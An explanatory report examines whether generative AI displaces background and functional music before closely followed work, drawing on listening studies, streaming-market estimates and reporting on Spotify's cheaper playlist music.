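# Does generative AI replace background creative work first? Evidence from music and other creative markets

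## The prediction and how to test it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or music from a short description. In music, it can now produce a finished recording. Google's Lyria 3 Pro, released in March 2026, turns a prompt into a song of up to three minutes with vocals, lyrics and a recognisable structure. In *Who Is AI Music For?*, the essayist Aaron Ross Powell (2026) judged its songs good enough that most people probably wouldn't notice one playing in a coffee shop.

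People who make music, pictures or text for a living therefore face displacement, meaning the loss of use, revenue or paid work because someone uses AI output instead. A common prediction is that AI will first replace work that audiences give little attention, such as study playlists, stock music in corporate videos and shop soundtracks. It would replace closely followed work later, if at all.

The music producer Yung Spielburg gave a clear version of the prediction in an AFP story that Malay Mail carried in July 2025. Spielburg expected musicians to win out over AI with "active" listeners, who care what an artist conveys, but to come under pressure in the music that people listen to "passively" while doing other things, such as cooking dinner. Spielburg also predicted that if listeners can't tell which tunes are AI-made, publishers and labels will probably opt for synthetic bands that earn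 no royalties. The producer works in an exposed part of the trade, with music in more than 2,000 episodes of television and anime, according to Sundance Collab's *Yung Spielburg*.

Others make the same prediction for different reasons. Dennis DeSantis, a music professor at the University of Rochester, told AFP that AI soundtracks had become a tempting way to save money in films, advertisements, shops and elevators. MIDiA Research warned in *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs* (DSPs are streaming services) that human-made background tracks "may not be long for this world", because the most passive listeners are unlikely to care who composed them. Several participants in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) said in open-ended answers that AI music could serve well for studying or relaxing. These are all informed guesses based on a plausible idea about what inattentive people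 will tolerate, and nobody making them had counted what AI had replaced.

### Attention, purpose and choice

Spielburg's cooking example combines three factors that can vary separately: how closely someone listens, what the music was made for, and whether the listener chose that particular music. Someone making dinner might barely listen to a favourite album, but the band made it for people to listen to, and the cook picked it by name out of everything on the service. An AI track in a similar style would be no substitute, because the cook wants that album.

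Background listening means hearing any music while mainly doing something else, so it tells us only about the listener's attention. Functional music is defined by its purpose, and is music or noise that someone makes for a use such as sleep, study or relaxation. Musicology Now's *Welcome to the Sound Wellness Revolution* traces the commercial form back to Muzak, the American company that began piping easy-listening music into shops and workplaces in the 1930s. Its modern example is Endel, a German company whose app generates endless soundscapes that adapt to the time of day or the listener's heart rate. Even with functional music, the purpose doesn't determine how closely people listen. Brian Eno, who coined the term "ambient music", wanted it to be "as ignorable as it is interesting", and many people sit down to listen to his work.

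In delegated choice, someone other than the audience selects the work. On KQED, the journalist Liz Pelly described the "lean back listener", who chooses a mood or a playlist category, presses play and leaves the rest to the service. Similarly, a shop owner chooses music for customers, and a video producer chooses it for viewers.

| Situation | Audience's attention | What the work was for | Who picks the track |
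|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite album during cooking | Low | Close listening | The listener |
| Sleep playlist on a streaming service | Low | Sleep | An editor or algorithm |
| Old pop hit in a supermarket | Low | Close listening | The shop or its supplier |
| Ambient album on headphones, lights off | High | Close listening or background | The listener |
| New score for a film's main scene | Fairly high | The scene | The director |

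If exposure to AI depends on low attention, the cook's album and the sleep playlist should be about equally exposed. If it depends on delegated choice, the album should be fairly safe and the film score should be exposed, however closely the audience is watching. We can't use the sleep playlist to tell the two explanations apart, because it combines low attention, a functional purpose and delegated choice. Works with only one or two of these features are better evidence.

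### When a buyer would switch

Why should low attention favour AI at all? The simple rule below makes the reasoning explicit. It is an illustration and not a published model. A buyer switches from human work to AI work when:

> c_H − c_A > a(v_H − v_A) + r

Here c_H and c_A are the costs of the human and the AI work to the buyer, and v_H and v_A are what each would be worth if the audience gave it full attention. *a* is the audience's attention, from 0 (nobody notices) to 1 (everyone is absorbed). The last term, *r*, is the legal and reputational risk of using AI, measured in money, such as the risk of a copyright claim or of customers finding out and objecting.

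Suppose a human track costs $50 to license and an AI track costs $1, so switching to AI saves $49. The AI track carries $5 of risk, and the human track would be worth $100 more under full attention (*a* = 1). At *a* = 0.1, the buyer who switches gives up $10 of value and takes on $5 of risk. That $15 total is less than the saving, so the buyer switches. At *a* = 1, the total is $105, so the buyer stays with the human track. The break-even point is *a* = 0.44.

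The rule also predicts the order in which buyers switch. With these costs, the buyer at *a* = 0.1 switches once the value gap falls below $440, while the buyer at *a* = 1 switches only when it falls below $44. If AI music starts far behind and improves steadily, background uses go first, as Spielburg expects. But if the gap falls to zero, attention no longer affects the decision, because the saving of $49 exceeds the risk of $5 at every value of *a*. The delay between the two switches depends on how fast the gap closes, and could be very short if AI music improves rapidly.

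Blind listening tests, in which most people fail to pick out the AI song, suggest that the difference in sound is now often small. But the size of the gap also depends on what people value besides sound. Powell gives the example of ska punk, where a prompt can produce a competent, generic song but not one by Mustard Plug, which is what a Mustard Plug fan wants. On this account, much of v_H comes from who made the work, which a blind test deliberately hides.

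Prices can upset the predicted order. Replacing a $5 library track with AI saves the buyer only $4, less than the $5 of risk, so the buyer has no reason to switch even if nobody is listening. Replacing a $5,000 commissioned score saves $4,999. If the value gap is $3,000 and the audience is fully attentive, lost value and risk total $3,005, so the buyer switches. AI can therefore replace expensive work that people notice before cheap work that they ignore. This seriously complicates the prediction, because a lot of background music was already cheap before AI arrived.

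Powell raises a different objection. AI can supply something to ignore, but it "can't do it better" than existing music, which can also serve people who want discovery or an old favourite. Under the rule, this is a strong point about listeners, because a streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever plays. Switching therefore saves nothing, and a saving of zero never exceeds the right-hand side. People who aren't listening closely have one less reason to refuse AI music, but that doesn't give them a reason to seek it out. The objection is much weaker for people who pay by the track or by the job, such as video producers and shops, because they do save money. A streaming service that picks tracks for lean-back listeners might save money too.

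The rule has a clear flaw because it assumes that value shrinks in proportion to attention. That is doubtful for functional consumption, where people use a work for some purpose other than the work itself. A sleeper isn't listening to a sleep track, but one loud cymbal would ruin it. AI may well do fine on such tracks, but that would be because simple, steady sound is easy to make, rather than because attention is low.

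Economists have published models similar to this rule. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models consumers who differ in their taste for quality, which plays roughly the part that attention plays above. AI content costs almost nothing per unit but can't exceed a fixed quality ceiling. It captures the low end of the market, human creators keep an expensive high end, and the middle empties out. Unlike the simple rule, the model also accounts for how a flood of AI content makes good work harder to find, which can hurt even people who never wanted that content. The result is less reassuring for top creators than it looks, because Zhang and Zhang assumed the quality ceiling and tuned their simulation so that some human creators, but not all, would survive. Taste is also an imperfect substitute for attention, since the same person can listen closely at a concert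 and barely notice the music while cooking an hour later.

Creators' choices also affect the value gap. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI content trained on that work. The AI content improves as more creators, and better ones, supply training data. Paying creators to share their data can therefore narrow the gap that protected them. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) includes a similar effect in its model of music licensing, where a musician's independent income shrinks as others license their catalogues and the AI improves, even if that musician refuses to license.

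### Four measures of displacement

"AI is replacing background music" could mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Share of supply is AI's part of what people upload or offer for sale. It is the easiest to count and the least informative, because a track costs almost nothing to make and may never be heard. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the streaming services' trade body DiMA, cites roughly 100,000 new tracks a day across the services, on top of more than 200 million already there.

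Share of use is AI's part of what people play, watch or read. It can differ greatly from AI's share of supply. On the French service Deezer, AI tracks make up a large share of uploads and a very small share of streams. Opinion is a separate measure. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported that listeners were becoming less receptive to AI music, but a person who dislikes the idea of AI music can still hear hours of it on a playlist without knowing. Much depends on disclosure, meaning whether anyone tells the audience that AI made the work.

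AI's share of revenue can differ from its share of use because some plays earn nothing. Spotify pays no royalties on streams it identifies as artificial, such as plays by bots. Since April 2024 it has also paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous year. Tens of millions of tracks fell below that line when Spotify announced the policy, and those with any plays had been earning about three cents a month on average. A million AI tracks that nobody plays would greatly change the supply figures but barely affect musicians' income.

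Lost paid work is the measure that matters most to creators, but it is the hardest to observe because a job that a client never offers leaves no record. The composer Leo Sidran told AFP in 2025 that work had slowed sharply since late 2024, and he suspected that clients who once wanted original or library music were using AI. He may be right, but a slowdown has many possible causes. Creators can also lose work to AI without any AI track appearing on a streaming service, so streaming data would miss these losses.

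### How money reaches musicians

Who gains from a switch to AI depends on how the human musician would have earned the money. A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* explains that the composition (the music and any lyrics) and the sound recording are separate works, often owned by different people. For example, a songwriter may own the composition and a record label the recording. An AI track can replace both, along with the work of the players and the studio.

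The two main forms of payment are licence fees and royalties. A licence fee buys permission to use the music, and the buyer often pays it once. A royalty is a continuing payment that rises and falls with use or revenue. To put music in a film, game or video, a producer needs a synchronization licence, and the University of Oregon's *Synch Rights for Video and Music* describes a one-time flat fee as the typical arrangement. For a commercial song, the producer must clear the composition and the recording separately. Production music, also known as stock or library music, avoids this step. Composers write it in advance for use in video, advertising and broadcasting, and in Britain, according to PRS for Music's *About Production Music*, one licence covers copying both the composition and the recording. Playing the finished work in public can still require a further licence. Contracts may also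 combine a fee with a royalty. *What's a Credit Worth?* assumes that musicians short of cash will accept a somewhat lower expected income if it is steadier, which helps explain why a musician might give up royalties for a flat fee.

Streaming services pay royalties but set no fixed price per play. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, about four-fifths of it for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. It pools the royalties and divides them among tracks by their share of all streams, a method called pro rata payment. An artist with 1% of the streams in a country therefore brings in 1% of the recording royalties there. The money goes to labels, distributors and publishers, who pay musicians according to their contracts.

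An example with two subscribers shows the effect. Ana and Ben each put $7 into the pool. Ben plays one band 10 times and Ana plays sleep tracks 10 times, so the band and the sleep tracks earn $7 each. The next month, Ana leaves the sleep tracks running all night and reaches 90 streams, while Ben again plays the band 10 times. The sleep tracks now have 90% of the streams and earn $12.60 of the $14 pool. The band earns $1.40, which is $5.60 less than the month before, even though both subscribers paid the same amount.

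Under the main alternative, user-centric payment, the service would divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played, and the band would still get Ben's $7. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, derive each method from its own set of fairness principles, and economists still disagree about which is better. Pro rata payment gives hours of background listening far more weight than a few plays by a devoted fan. MIDiA Research's *PLAY* points out that because the pool is finite, more passive listening across the market lowers the rate per stream for everyone.

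Spotify has made one exception based on what a recording is for. In 2023, it announced a minimum length for white noise, nature sounds and similar recordings, so that two minutes of noise would count as one royalty-bearing stream instead of four (Fortune, 2023). Most other background music still counts in full.

The form of payment determines who keeps the saving from AI. A shop or video producer that replaces a $50 licence with a $1 track saves $49. On a pro rata streaming service, an AI sleep track that draws streams away from a human one saves the service nothing, because the royalty pool stays the same size and the money goes to whoever uploaded the AI track. The service saves money only if it pays less for the AI track than for the human one. A label gains if it owns the AI recording and owes no performer a share, which is the incentive behind Spielburg's forecast about synthetic bands.

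## How much listening is done in the background

Streaming services record every track they play, but not whether the subscriber was paying attention. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much, because few people remember what was playing while they did the dishes several days ago. Psychologists instead use experience sampling, in which they prompt people at random times over several days and ask what they are doing and what music, if any, they are hearing. The random timing captures ordinary moments that people wouldn't think to mention in an interview.

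### Music usually accompanies something else

Ivaldi, Sloboda and O'Neill (2001), in *Functions of Music in Everyday Life*, gave eight non-musicians aged 18 to 40 pagers that went off once at random in every two-hour period between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. for a week. At each prompt, participants filled in a diary as soon as they could. They heard music in 44% of episodes, but listening was the main focus in only a few. The 44% is a rough number, because eight people on this schedule can receive at most 392 prompts and the study was partly a test of the method. Music also tended to leave people more positive and alert, particularly when they had some choice over it.

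A much larger study supports the main finding. North, Hargreaves and Hargreaves (2004), in *Uses of music in everyday life*, sent one text message a day for 14 days to 346 people. Participants usually heard music while doing something other than deliberately listening to it. They heard it most often at home and in the evening, especially between 10 and 11 p.m. Few episodes happened in public places, so the shops and elevators in many versions of the prediction account for little of what people report hearing, though they may well hear more than they notice. Both studies came out before Spotify launched in 2008, so background listening was already normal before Spotify's playlists.

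*Music-listening in everyday life* (Krause, North and Hewitt, 2015) gives the most detail on choice. Its 177 participants, recruited largely through a Scottish university, received two texts a day for a week, each asking about the most recent music they had heard in the previous two hours. They answered 2,375 of the 2,478 texts, and had heard music on 46.3% of those occasions. A single song in two hours was enough to count, so this figure is not the share of waking time spent hearing music. Participants also rated how much choice they had over the music and how much attention they paid to it, from 1 (none) to 7 (total).

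| How people heard the music | Share of episodes | Mean choice | Mean attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 27.4% | 3.55 | 3.74 |
| Portable MP3 player | 13.7% | 6.11 | 5.03 |
| Own collection on a computer | 11.0% | 6.15 | 5.12 |
| Television | 10.1% | 2.63 | 3.66 |
| Streaming on a computer | 6.0% | 5.57 | 4.89 |
| Recorded music in public | 4.6% | 1.12 | 2.69 |
| Live music in public | 3.8% | 3.06 | 5.97 |

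Phones, computers, stereos and portable players all had mean choice ratings above 5, and together they made up 54% of episodes. The other 46% came from radio, television and public places, where people had much less choice about the music.

Choice and attention mostly rise and fall together in these data, which is inconvenient for anyone trying to tell which of them protects human music from AI. Live music is the exception. People gave it the closest attention of all but reported fairly little choice over it, perhaps because the category includes church services. (Krause and colleagues describe live music as highly chosen in their conclusion, which doesn't fit their own mean rating of 3.06.)

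The attention ratings also show that "background" listening covers a wide range of attention. People rated their attention to their own music at about 5 out of 7, which is high for something they mostly listen to while doing other things. On the switching rule's 0-to-1 attention scale, that would be roughly 0.67, compared with 0.28 for recorded music in public. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that many people with music on in the background are half listening and would notice if it got worse.

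These ratings are probably too high. People can't report music they never noticed, and a two-hour delay gives them time to forget music they did notice. The sample was also unusually diligent and interested in music. Krause and colleagues excluded another 193 people who agreed to take part but completed fewer than 12 of the 14 responses. Of those who remained, 41% were students, and only 17% rated the importance of music in their lives at or below the middle of the scale.

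In an earlier experience-sampling study, Greasley and Lamont (2011) found that people often gave enjoyment as a reason for hearing music, along with passing the time, creating an atmosphere and helping concentration. So someone can have music on to get through a dull task and still care quite a lot which music it is.

The newest figures cover only work at a computer. In *Background Music Listening During Computer-Based Work*, Bergman and Peretz (2026) asked 70 people to estimate what percentage of that time they spent listening to music. The average was 41% in the abstract and 44% in the results section. Answers varied widely, with 19% of participants never playing music while working and 33% playing it for at least two-thirds of the time. People who believed that music helped them concentrate played far more of it (a correlation of 0.78), but we can't tell from the survey whether it did.

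Bergman and Peretz recruited participants through personal contacts and social media rather than at random, and about half worked in high tech. They asked how much music people played, but not which music. At the 41% average, someone who spends 30 hours a week at a computer plays about 12 hours of background music. Those hours could be filled by a "deep focus" playlist or by Radiohead, and an AI supplier's prospects are very different in the two cases.

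### The same people also listen closely

Hesmondhalgh and Campos Valverde (2025), in *Living with music in the digital age*, recruited 22 people in England, both casual listeners and enthusiasts, to keep diaries of their musical experiences for 21 days in 2023. They interviewed the participants before and after. The researchers were responding to critics, including Liz Pelly, who argue that streaming encourages people to use music as a tool for managing their mood and to pay less attention to the artist.

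The diarists did engage in functional consumption, using music as a tool, but they often chose particular artists or records rather than functional music. Theo, who works in a clothes shop, played the pop-punk band Sum 41 to stay focused at work. Josh, a data analyst, listened to rappers such as Headie One and Bugzy Malone to get through his spreadsheets. Ashley, tired after a long day and facing a cycle ride home, wanted something calming and put on an album by the Malian musicians Ali Farka Touré and Toumani Diabaté.

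Sleep ought to be the easiest case for AI, but Ashley chose a favourite artist to fall asleep to. Ashley first tried their own monthly playlist, but found some of the songs too jarring. They then found a Flaming Lips album too dramatic, and settled on one by Sufjan Stevens that had worked before. Oleg Stavitsky, the chief executive of the soundscape company Endel, argued in Billboard's *How Generative AI Can Transform ‘Functional Music’ Into an Artist-Driven Experience* that sleepers care first and foremost whether a track works, and that reaching for a favourite artist at bedtime is counterintuitive. Ashley's choice is consistent with the first claim but not the second.

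This case also shows that a listener can pay close attention when choosing music and none later. Ashley slept through some of the album but was awake when rejecting the two alternatives. The listener has to accept a replacement at the moment of choice, and measuring attention halfway through the night would miss this. This applies only to people who choose for themselves. If an editor or an algorithm chooses, the sleeper's taste matters much less.

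An extreme example of background listening is an album of silent 30-second tracks by Vulfpeck, a funk band from Michigan. Each track was just long enough to count as a play on Spotify, and the band asked fans to stream the album on repeat while they slept. According to MusicREDEF's *Music for Airpods* (2023), it earned about $20,000 in a month or so before Spotify took it down. Software could have made an identical album, but fans played this one to support the band.

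The same diaries also record close listening. Theo fell asleep to a YouTube channel that edits old Disney songs to sound as if they were playing in the next room. But in the same three weeks, he also listened to Beatles albums on vinyl with a friend, argued about what makes a perfect album and tried Brian Eno's *Music for Airports* for the first time. Mia put on the singer Yebba to wind down after work and ended up singing passionately.

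Some diarists also cared about music that other people had chosen. Josh was "perturbed" by the pop music in a shopping centre because he wanted something more rhythmic, while Rita enjoyed the hold music on a call about her phone. Hesmondhalgh and Campos Valverde don't use their 22 diarists to estimate how common each kind of listening is. But the diaries show that the public can't be neatly divided into active listeners who will stay with human musicians and passive listeners who are ready to switch to AI music.

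### How big is functional music?

In an undated help page, *Functional music*, Spotify says that functional music makes up a "very small amount" of its total streams, which is odd if so much listening happens in the background. Its examples are sleep sounds, light piano, meditation beats and non-music noise. Spotify says the amount hasn't changed significantly in a decade, but gives no number.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how background listening is defined. Theo is listening in the background when he works to Sum 41, but Spotify would presumably count the music as punk. The company hasn't always made its definition clear. MIDiA Research summarised an earlier Spotify statement as saying that background music listening on the platform had stayed "consistent, and low" for a decade. That is plausible if it refers to sleep sounds and light piano, but very hard to reconcile with the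 sampling studies if it covers all music that people play while doing something else.

A category can also keep a stable share of the market while growing a great deal. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs analysts found the number of audio streams grew about 2.5 times between 2017 and 2022. A category with a constant share would have grown by the same factor.

The best-known estimate of functional listening is 120 billion streams a year, which circulated in the music press in early 2023. MusicREDEF attributed the figure to an estimate Endel made the year before. Endel sells functional soundscapes and wants record labels as partners, so it benefits if the market looks large. Spotify has the opposite incentive because it has faced criticism over how it stocks its mood playlists. Elias Leight of Billboard valued the 120 billion streams at $630 million a year to rights holders. That is about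 half a cent per stream, which may be too high, since Spotify says background genres tend to command lower royalty rates.

Endel's numbers don't fit together well:

- In April 2023, Stavitsky put functional music at 10 billion streams a month, which is the same 120 billion a year. According to *ChatGPT Is Knock Knock Knockin' on Spotify's Door* (2023), this was double the previous year's total and 7% to 10% of the streaming market. But if the total had just doubled, it should have been about 60 billion a year in 2022, when Endel reportedly estimated 120 billion.
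- In May 2023, Stavitsky gave the same 10 billion a month to Ostertag (2023), in *Tech CEO Corner*, but called it roughly 5% of all music listened to.
- When Universal Music Group announced a partnership with Endel that year, the estimate was 15 billion a month, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *From Universal's AI sound startup partnership to the 120,000 tracks hitting streaming*. Endel's examples of functional music now included music for running, which for many people means ordinary dance or rock.

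We can check the percentages against total streams. InvestmentWiki's *Music Industry* gives 4.115 trillion audio streams worldwide in 2023, up 749.9 billion from about 3.37 trillion in 2022. The 2023 total looks about right, because Music Business Worldwide's *Global audio streams jumped 14% in 2024 to 4.8 trillion* implies about 4.2 trillion for 2023. The 120 billion functional streams would then be 3.6% of audio streams in 2022 or 2.9% in 2023. If we include music videos, the 2023 total exceeds 7 trillion and the functional share drops to 1.7%. Stavitsky's 10% would be right only if the whole market were 1.2 trillion streams. Even the higher estimate of 15 billion a month is only 4.4% of audio streams in 2023.

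So Endel and Spotify may not disagree much about the facts. Three or four percent of streams is a large market for a start-up, but Spotify could reasonably call it very small. Neither company has shown how it decided which streams to count. Total streams have also kept growing, reaching 5 trillion in 2025 according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Music streams hit 5 trillion in 2025* (2026), so we can't infer today's share from a 2022 estimate.

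Stream counts also measure this kind of listening poorly. Eight hours of sleep music counts as 240 streams if it plays as two-minute tracks, but as one view if it plays as a single YouTube video. YouTube's *The sound of focus* (2025) reports more than 4.8 billion views for one channel, Soothing Relaxation, and describes long running times as typical of the genre. Those views could represent an enormous number of hours, none of which appear in Spotify's share. That share also excludes listening inside Endel's own app, which Musicology Now lists at $14.99 a month.

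Functional music looks much bigger in playlist rankings. A Billboard newsletter carried by Radio X reported that eight of Apple Music's top 20 playlists were ambient or wellness playlists, with Sleep Sounds in first place every day. But a genre can have a top-ranked playlist without having a large share of streams, because fans of pop and rap find much of their music in other ways. The newsletter said that editorial playlists no longer drive streams for those genres as they once did, while an ambient musician quoted in it said that once an ambient track gets onto playlists, nearly all of its plays come from them. Functional music may therefore be a small category whose listeners are unusually likely to let someone else choose the tracks. That would make it more exposed to AI than listeners' low attention alone would suggest, because a few playlist editors can change what a very large number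 of people hear.

### The exposed market depends on the definition

The size of the market that AI might take first varies enormously with what we count:

| What counts as exposed | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All music heard while doing something else | Most listening episodes | Ivaldi and colleagues; North and colleagues |
| Music from radio, television and public places | 46% of episodes | Krause and colleagues |
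| Recorded music in public places | 4.6% of episodes | Krause and colleagues |
| Functional music on all services | 3% to 4% of audio streams | Endel's 120 billion, divided by total streams |
| Functional music on Spotify | "Very small", with no number | Spotify |

Episodes and streams aren't interchangeable, so the rows give only a sense of scale, but the differences are far too large for the units to explain. If only half of the audio streams in 2023 accompanied some other activity, that would be about 2 trillion streams, or 17 times Endel's estimate. As Yung Spielburg describes it, the prediction includes the music people play while cooking dinner, so it covers most of the music business. If it applied only to sleep sounds and study beats, it would cover a few percent of the business and could come true in full without most musicians losing much income.

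For an AI supplier, the promising part of the market probably lies between these extremes, in ordinary songs that a service picks for someone who is busy with something else. An example is an indie mix that keeps playing after the chosen album ends. Spotify's functional category leaves these songs out, and the diaries suggest that people who pick their own background music are harder to win over. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much listening falls in this middle group. The 46% from Krause and colleagues comes closest, but it mostly reflects radio and television, and they collected it when computer streaming made up only 6% of listening episodes.

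## Spotify's playlists and cheaper background music

Spotify's editors maintain playlists such as Peaceful Piano and Deep Focus for people who want background music while they do something else. Very large numbers of listeners therefore let Spotify choose the tracks. Since 2016, journalists have reported that Spotify fills many of the places on these playlists with music that costs it less. Most of the evidence predates tools that can generate a passable song from a prompt, so it shows how Spotify supplied background music when the cheaper option was still music made by people.

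The playlists grew out of a change of strategy around 2012. In an interview for Phantom Power's *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, Liz Pelly said that Spotify first promoted itself as an easy way to reach all the music a user could imagine. A person close to the company told her that Spotify then commissioned a study, which found that the vast majority of users wanted a lean-back experience. In about December 2012, Spotify replaced its plain front page with hazy pictures of people driving or lying in hammocks. It also bought Tunigo, which made playlists for moods and moments. Another of Pelly's interviewees said an early goal of the playlists was to reduce the "cognitive work" of opening the app.

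### The "fake artist" reports

The first report of cheaper music on these playlists appeared in August 2016, in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify is making its own records… and putting them on playlists*. The trade site's unnamed sources claimed that Spotify was paying producers a flat fee plus expenses for tracks that followed its guidelines. The tracks were mostly instrumental, in styles such as jazz, chill and peaceful piano. The sources said Spotify kept the copyright in the recordings and released them under invented names.

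The project was small. The site knew of five such tracks with more than 500,000 streams each, and its sources described it as an experiment in controlling playlist quality. But Spotify was in a dispute with the three major labels over the 55% of revenue it paid for recordings, so it had an interest in music from other suppliers.

Spotify didn't comment until July 2017, after the website Vulture repeated the claim. It then denied ever having created artists for its playlists, calling the story "categorically untrue, full stop". It said it owned no rights and paid royalties on every track. Music Business Worldwide responded with a list of 50 artist names that seemed to have no presence outside Spotify but had 520 million streams between them. Senior music executives told the site anonymously that outside producers were accepting very low rates, and that Spotify wanted to cut its costs and weaken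 the labels. Some of these executives worked for labels competing for the same playlist places, and the site published no contract to support their claims.

At least some of the names belonged to working musicians. Music Business Worldwide's *So… who's actually behind Spotify's fake artists?* describes searches of an American songwriting database that linked two of the acts, Deep Watch and Piotr Miteska, to the songwriters Andreas Romdhane and Josef Svedlund. The term "fake artist" is therefore slightly misleading, because the performer was fictional but real people wrote the music. Less than two years later, the same 50 names had 2.85 billion streams, more than five times the original total, according to *Ever get the feeling you've been cheated?*.

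### Twenty songwriters and 500 names

The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter produced much firmer evidence in 2022. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Remember Spotify’s fake artists?*, it obtained a list of 830 artist names linked to Firefly Entertainment, a record company in Karlstad, Sweden. At least 495 of them had music on Spotify's own playlists. The newspaper checked only 100 of several thousand playlists, so the real number was probably higher. It then searched the register of STIM, the Swedish songwriters' royalty society, and found that about 20 people had written the music for more than 500 of the names. One composer used 62 names and reached 7.7 million listeners a month.

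Firefly's revenue had grown tenfold in three years, to about $7 million a year. Dagens Nyheter also reported that one of Firefly's founders had a close personal relationship with Nick Holmstén, who ran Spotify's playlist strategy until 2019. Firefly's chief executive, Peter Classon, denied that the company had any relationship that could affect the playlists.

At about the same time, another Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, reported that Spotify had directly commissioned the pop musician Christer Sandelin in 2015 to make instrumental music for its chillout playlists. This supports an important part of the 2016 story but doesn't strictly contradict Spotify's denial, because a company can commission music without owning it or inventing the artist's name.

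Sandelin's label, Chillmi, also provides a rough check on the claim that Spotify paid less for this music. Its 2,500 songs had 2.5 billion Spotify streams, and its parent company had earned between $540,000 and $1.7 million a year for five years. Even if the company had earned $1.7 million every year, the total would be $8.5 million, or about a third of a cent per stream. Music Business Worldwide had valued the streams of its 50 names at nearly 0.6 cents each. A lower royalty rate could explain the difference, but so could a distributor's cut or streams from before those five years.

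In 2024, Dagens Nyheter identified an even more prolific composer, Johan Röhr. He had recorded under 656 names and passed 15 billion streams, according to Complete Music Update's *Mood music maker scores fifteen billion streams* (2024).

If 20 songwriters can supply more than 500 artist profiles, a shortage of tracks was never much of an obstacle to filling a sleep playlist. This matters for forecasts about AI, because people often name the ability to produce unlimited music as its great advantage. AI music would have to be cheaper to win places on these playlists.

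### Perfect Fit Content

Dagens Nyheter found out who wrote the music, but not why Spotify's editors kept choosing it. Pelly offered an explanation in a long article that Harper's Magazine published in December 2024. According to MusicRadar's *What I uncovered was an elaborate internal program*, Pelly spent more than a year interviewing former employees and musicians and reviewing internal records and Slack messages. Pelly found a programme that Spotify staff called Perfect Fit Content, or PFC.

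In the programme Pelly describes, a production company hires musicians to record tracks in a style that suits a playlist. The musicians often give up their rights and any later royalties. A jazz musician told Pelly that the work meant listening to tracks already on the playlists, writing charts for similar ones, and recording several in a session with other players. The production company supplies the tracks to Spotify at a lower royalty rate, and Spotify's staff place them on playlists. This differs from the 2016 story, in which Spotify paid the producers itself and kept the recordings.

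The programme began in 2017, according to The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024). It covered playlists such as Cocktail Jazz, Bossa Nova Dinner and Deep Focus, which had over 4.5 million subscribers. Pelly found that by 2023 the PFC team was monitoring several hundred playlists. A former employee said that editors could see which tracks came with "improved margins", and others described growing pressure to use them. Pelly reported that Spotify sidelined or replaced editors who resisted.

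One of Pelly's sources summed up the reasoning as "if the user doesn't notice, then it's fine". This is the low-attention argument for AI, applied to human musicians several years earlier. But listening figures can show only that people kept playing the playlist. Someone asleep or working may not skip a dull track, and some who preferred the old selection may not have realised it had changed.

The best evidence that cheaper music displaced better-known musicians comes from one playlist, Ambient Chill. In late 2017, the music writer David Turner found that stock music, much of it from the Swedish company Epidemic Sound, had replaced artists such as Brian Eno and Jon Hopkins on the playlist. Pelly's sources describe the same thing across many playlists. Nobody has published figures for how many musicians lost places or how much income they lost, so we don't know how large this displacement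 was.

### Spotify's reply

Spotify disputes the interpretation more than the facts. On its help page about functional music, Spotify says that licensed third parties create, own and upload all the music on the service, and that Spotify makes none, "with AI or without it". Much of the functional music comes from established production companies run by professional musicians. Spotify says it works with these specialist licensors and builds playlists around what people already search for. It compares the licensors to country or hip-hop labels, whose music naturally does well on playlists in those genres.

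Spotify also defends the invented names, saying that musicians and production companies choose them and that production musicians have used pseudonyms for decades, often to keep commercial work separate from personal projects. It confirms that background music has long tended to earn lower royalty rates and that "this can be the case on Spotify, too". It argues that functional music doesn't harm ambient artists because the two don't compete for the same audience, and people who want artful ambient music will look for it.

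In a statement to MIDiA Research about Pelly's article, Spotify said its editors choose what "positively resonates" with users. It said the terms of its licensing agreements vary but none guarantees a place on a playlist. It has also repeatedly described this kind of music as a small part of the service.

Most of this is compatible with Pelly's account. Spotify accepts that it works with production companies and that some background music is cheaper. The main dispute is whether its editors favoured tracks because they were cheaper. The statement about agreements doesn't settle that, because a service can prefer low-cost music without promising to playlist it.

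The claim about separate audiences is harder to accept, because Brian Eno's tracks and the Epidemic Sound tracks were competing for places on the same playlist. It may be true of people who search for Eno by name, but the genre depends heavily on playlists, so losing those places matters a great deal.

### Who gets the saving?

Spotify's contracts are private, so nobody outside the companies knows how much it saves by using cheaper music, but a hypothetical example shows who could gain. Suppose a streaming service has $1,000 of revenue and a royalty pool of $700. A group of ambient musicians has 10% of the streams, so it earns $70. The service's editors then replace the musicians' tracks with cheaper ones that attract the same number of streams but earn half the usual rate. The new supplier receives $35, which leaves $35 of the original $70.

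| Who receives the money | Before the switch | Service keeps the $35 | The $35 returns to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ambient musicians | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| Cheaper supplier | $0 | $35 | $35 |
| All other musicians | $630 | $630 | $665 |
| Streaming service | $300 | $335 | $300 |

The ambient musicians lose $70 either way. If the service keeps the saving, its own share rises by nearly 12% and other musicians gain nothing. If the money returns to the pool, the other musicians earn almost 6% more and the service has no direct financial reason to make the switch. (The last column gives the whole $35 to the other musicians. If the cheaper tracks instead earned half of the new, higher rate, their supplier would get about $37 and the others about $663.)

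In general, the amount left over is:

> royalty pool × share of streams moved × (1 − relative royalty rate)

At 3% of streams, roughly the low end of the estimates for functional music, the same half rate would free up $10.50, or about 1% of revenue. That is a small gain, but a useful one for a streaming company that pays out most of its revenue.

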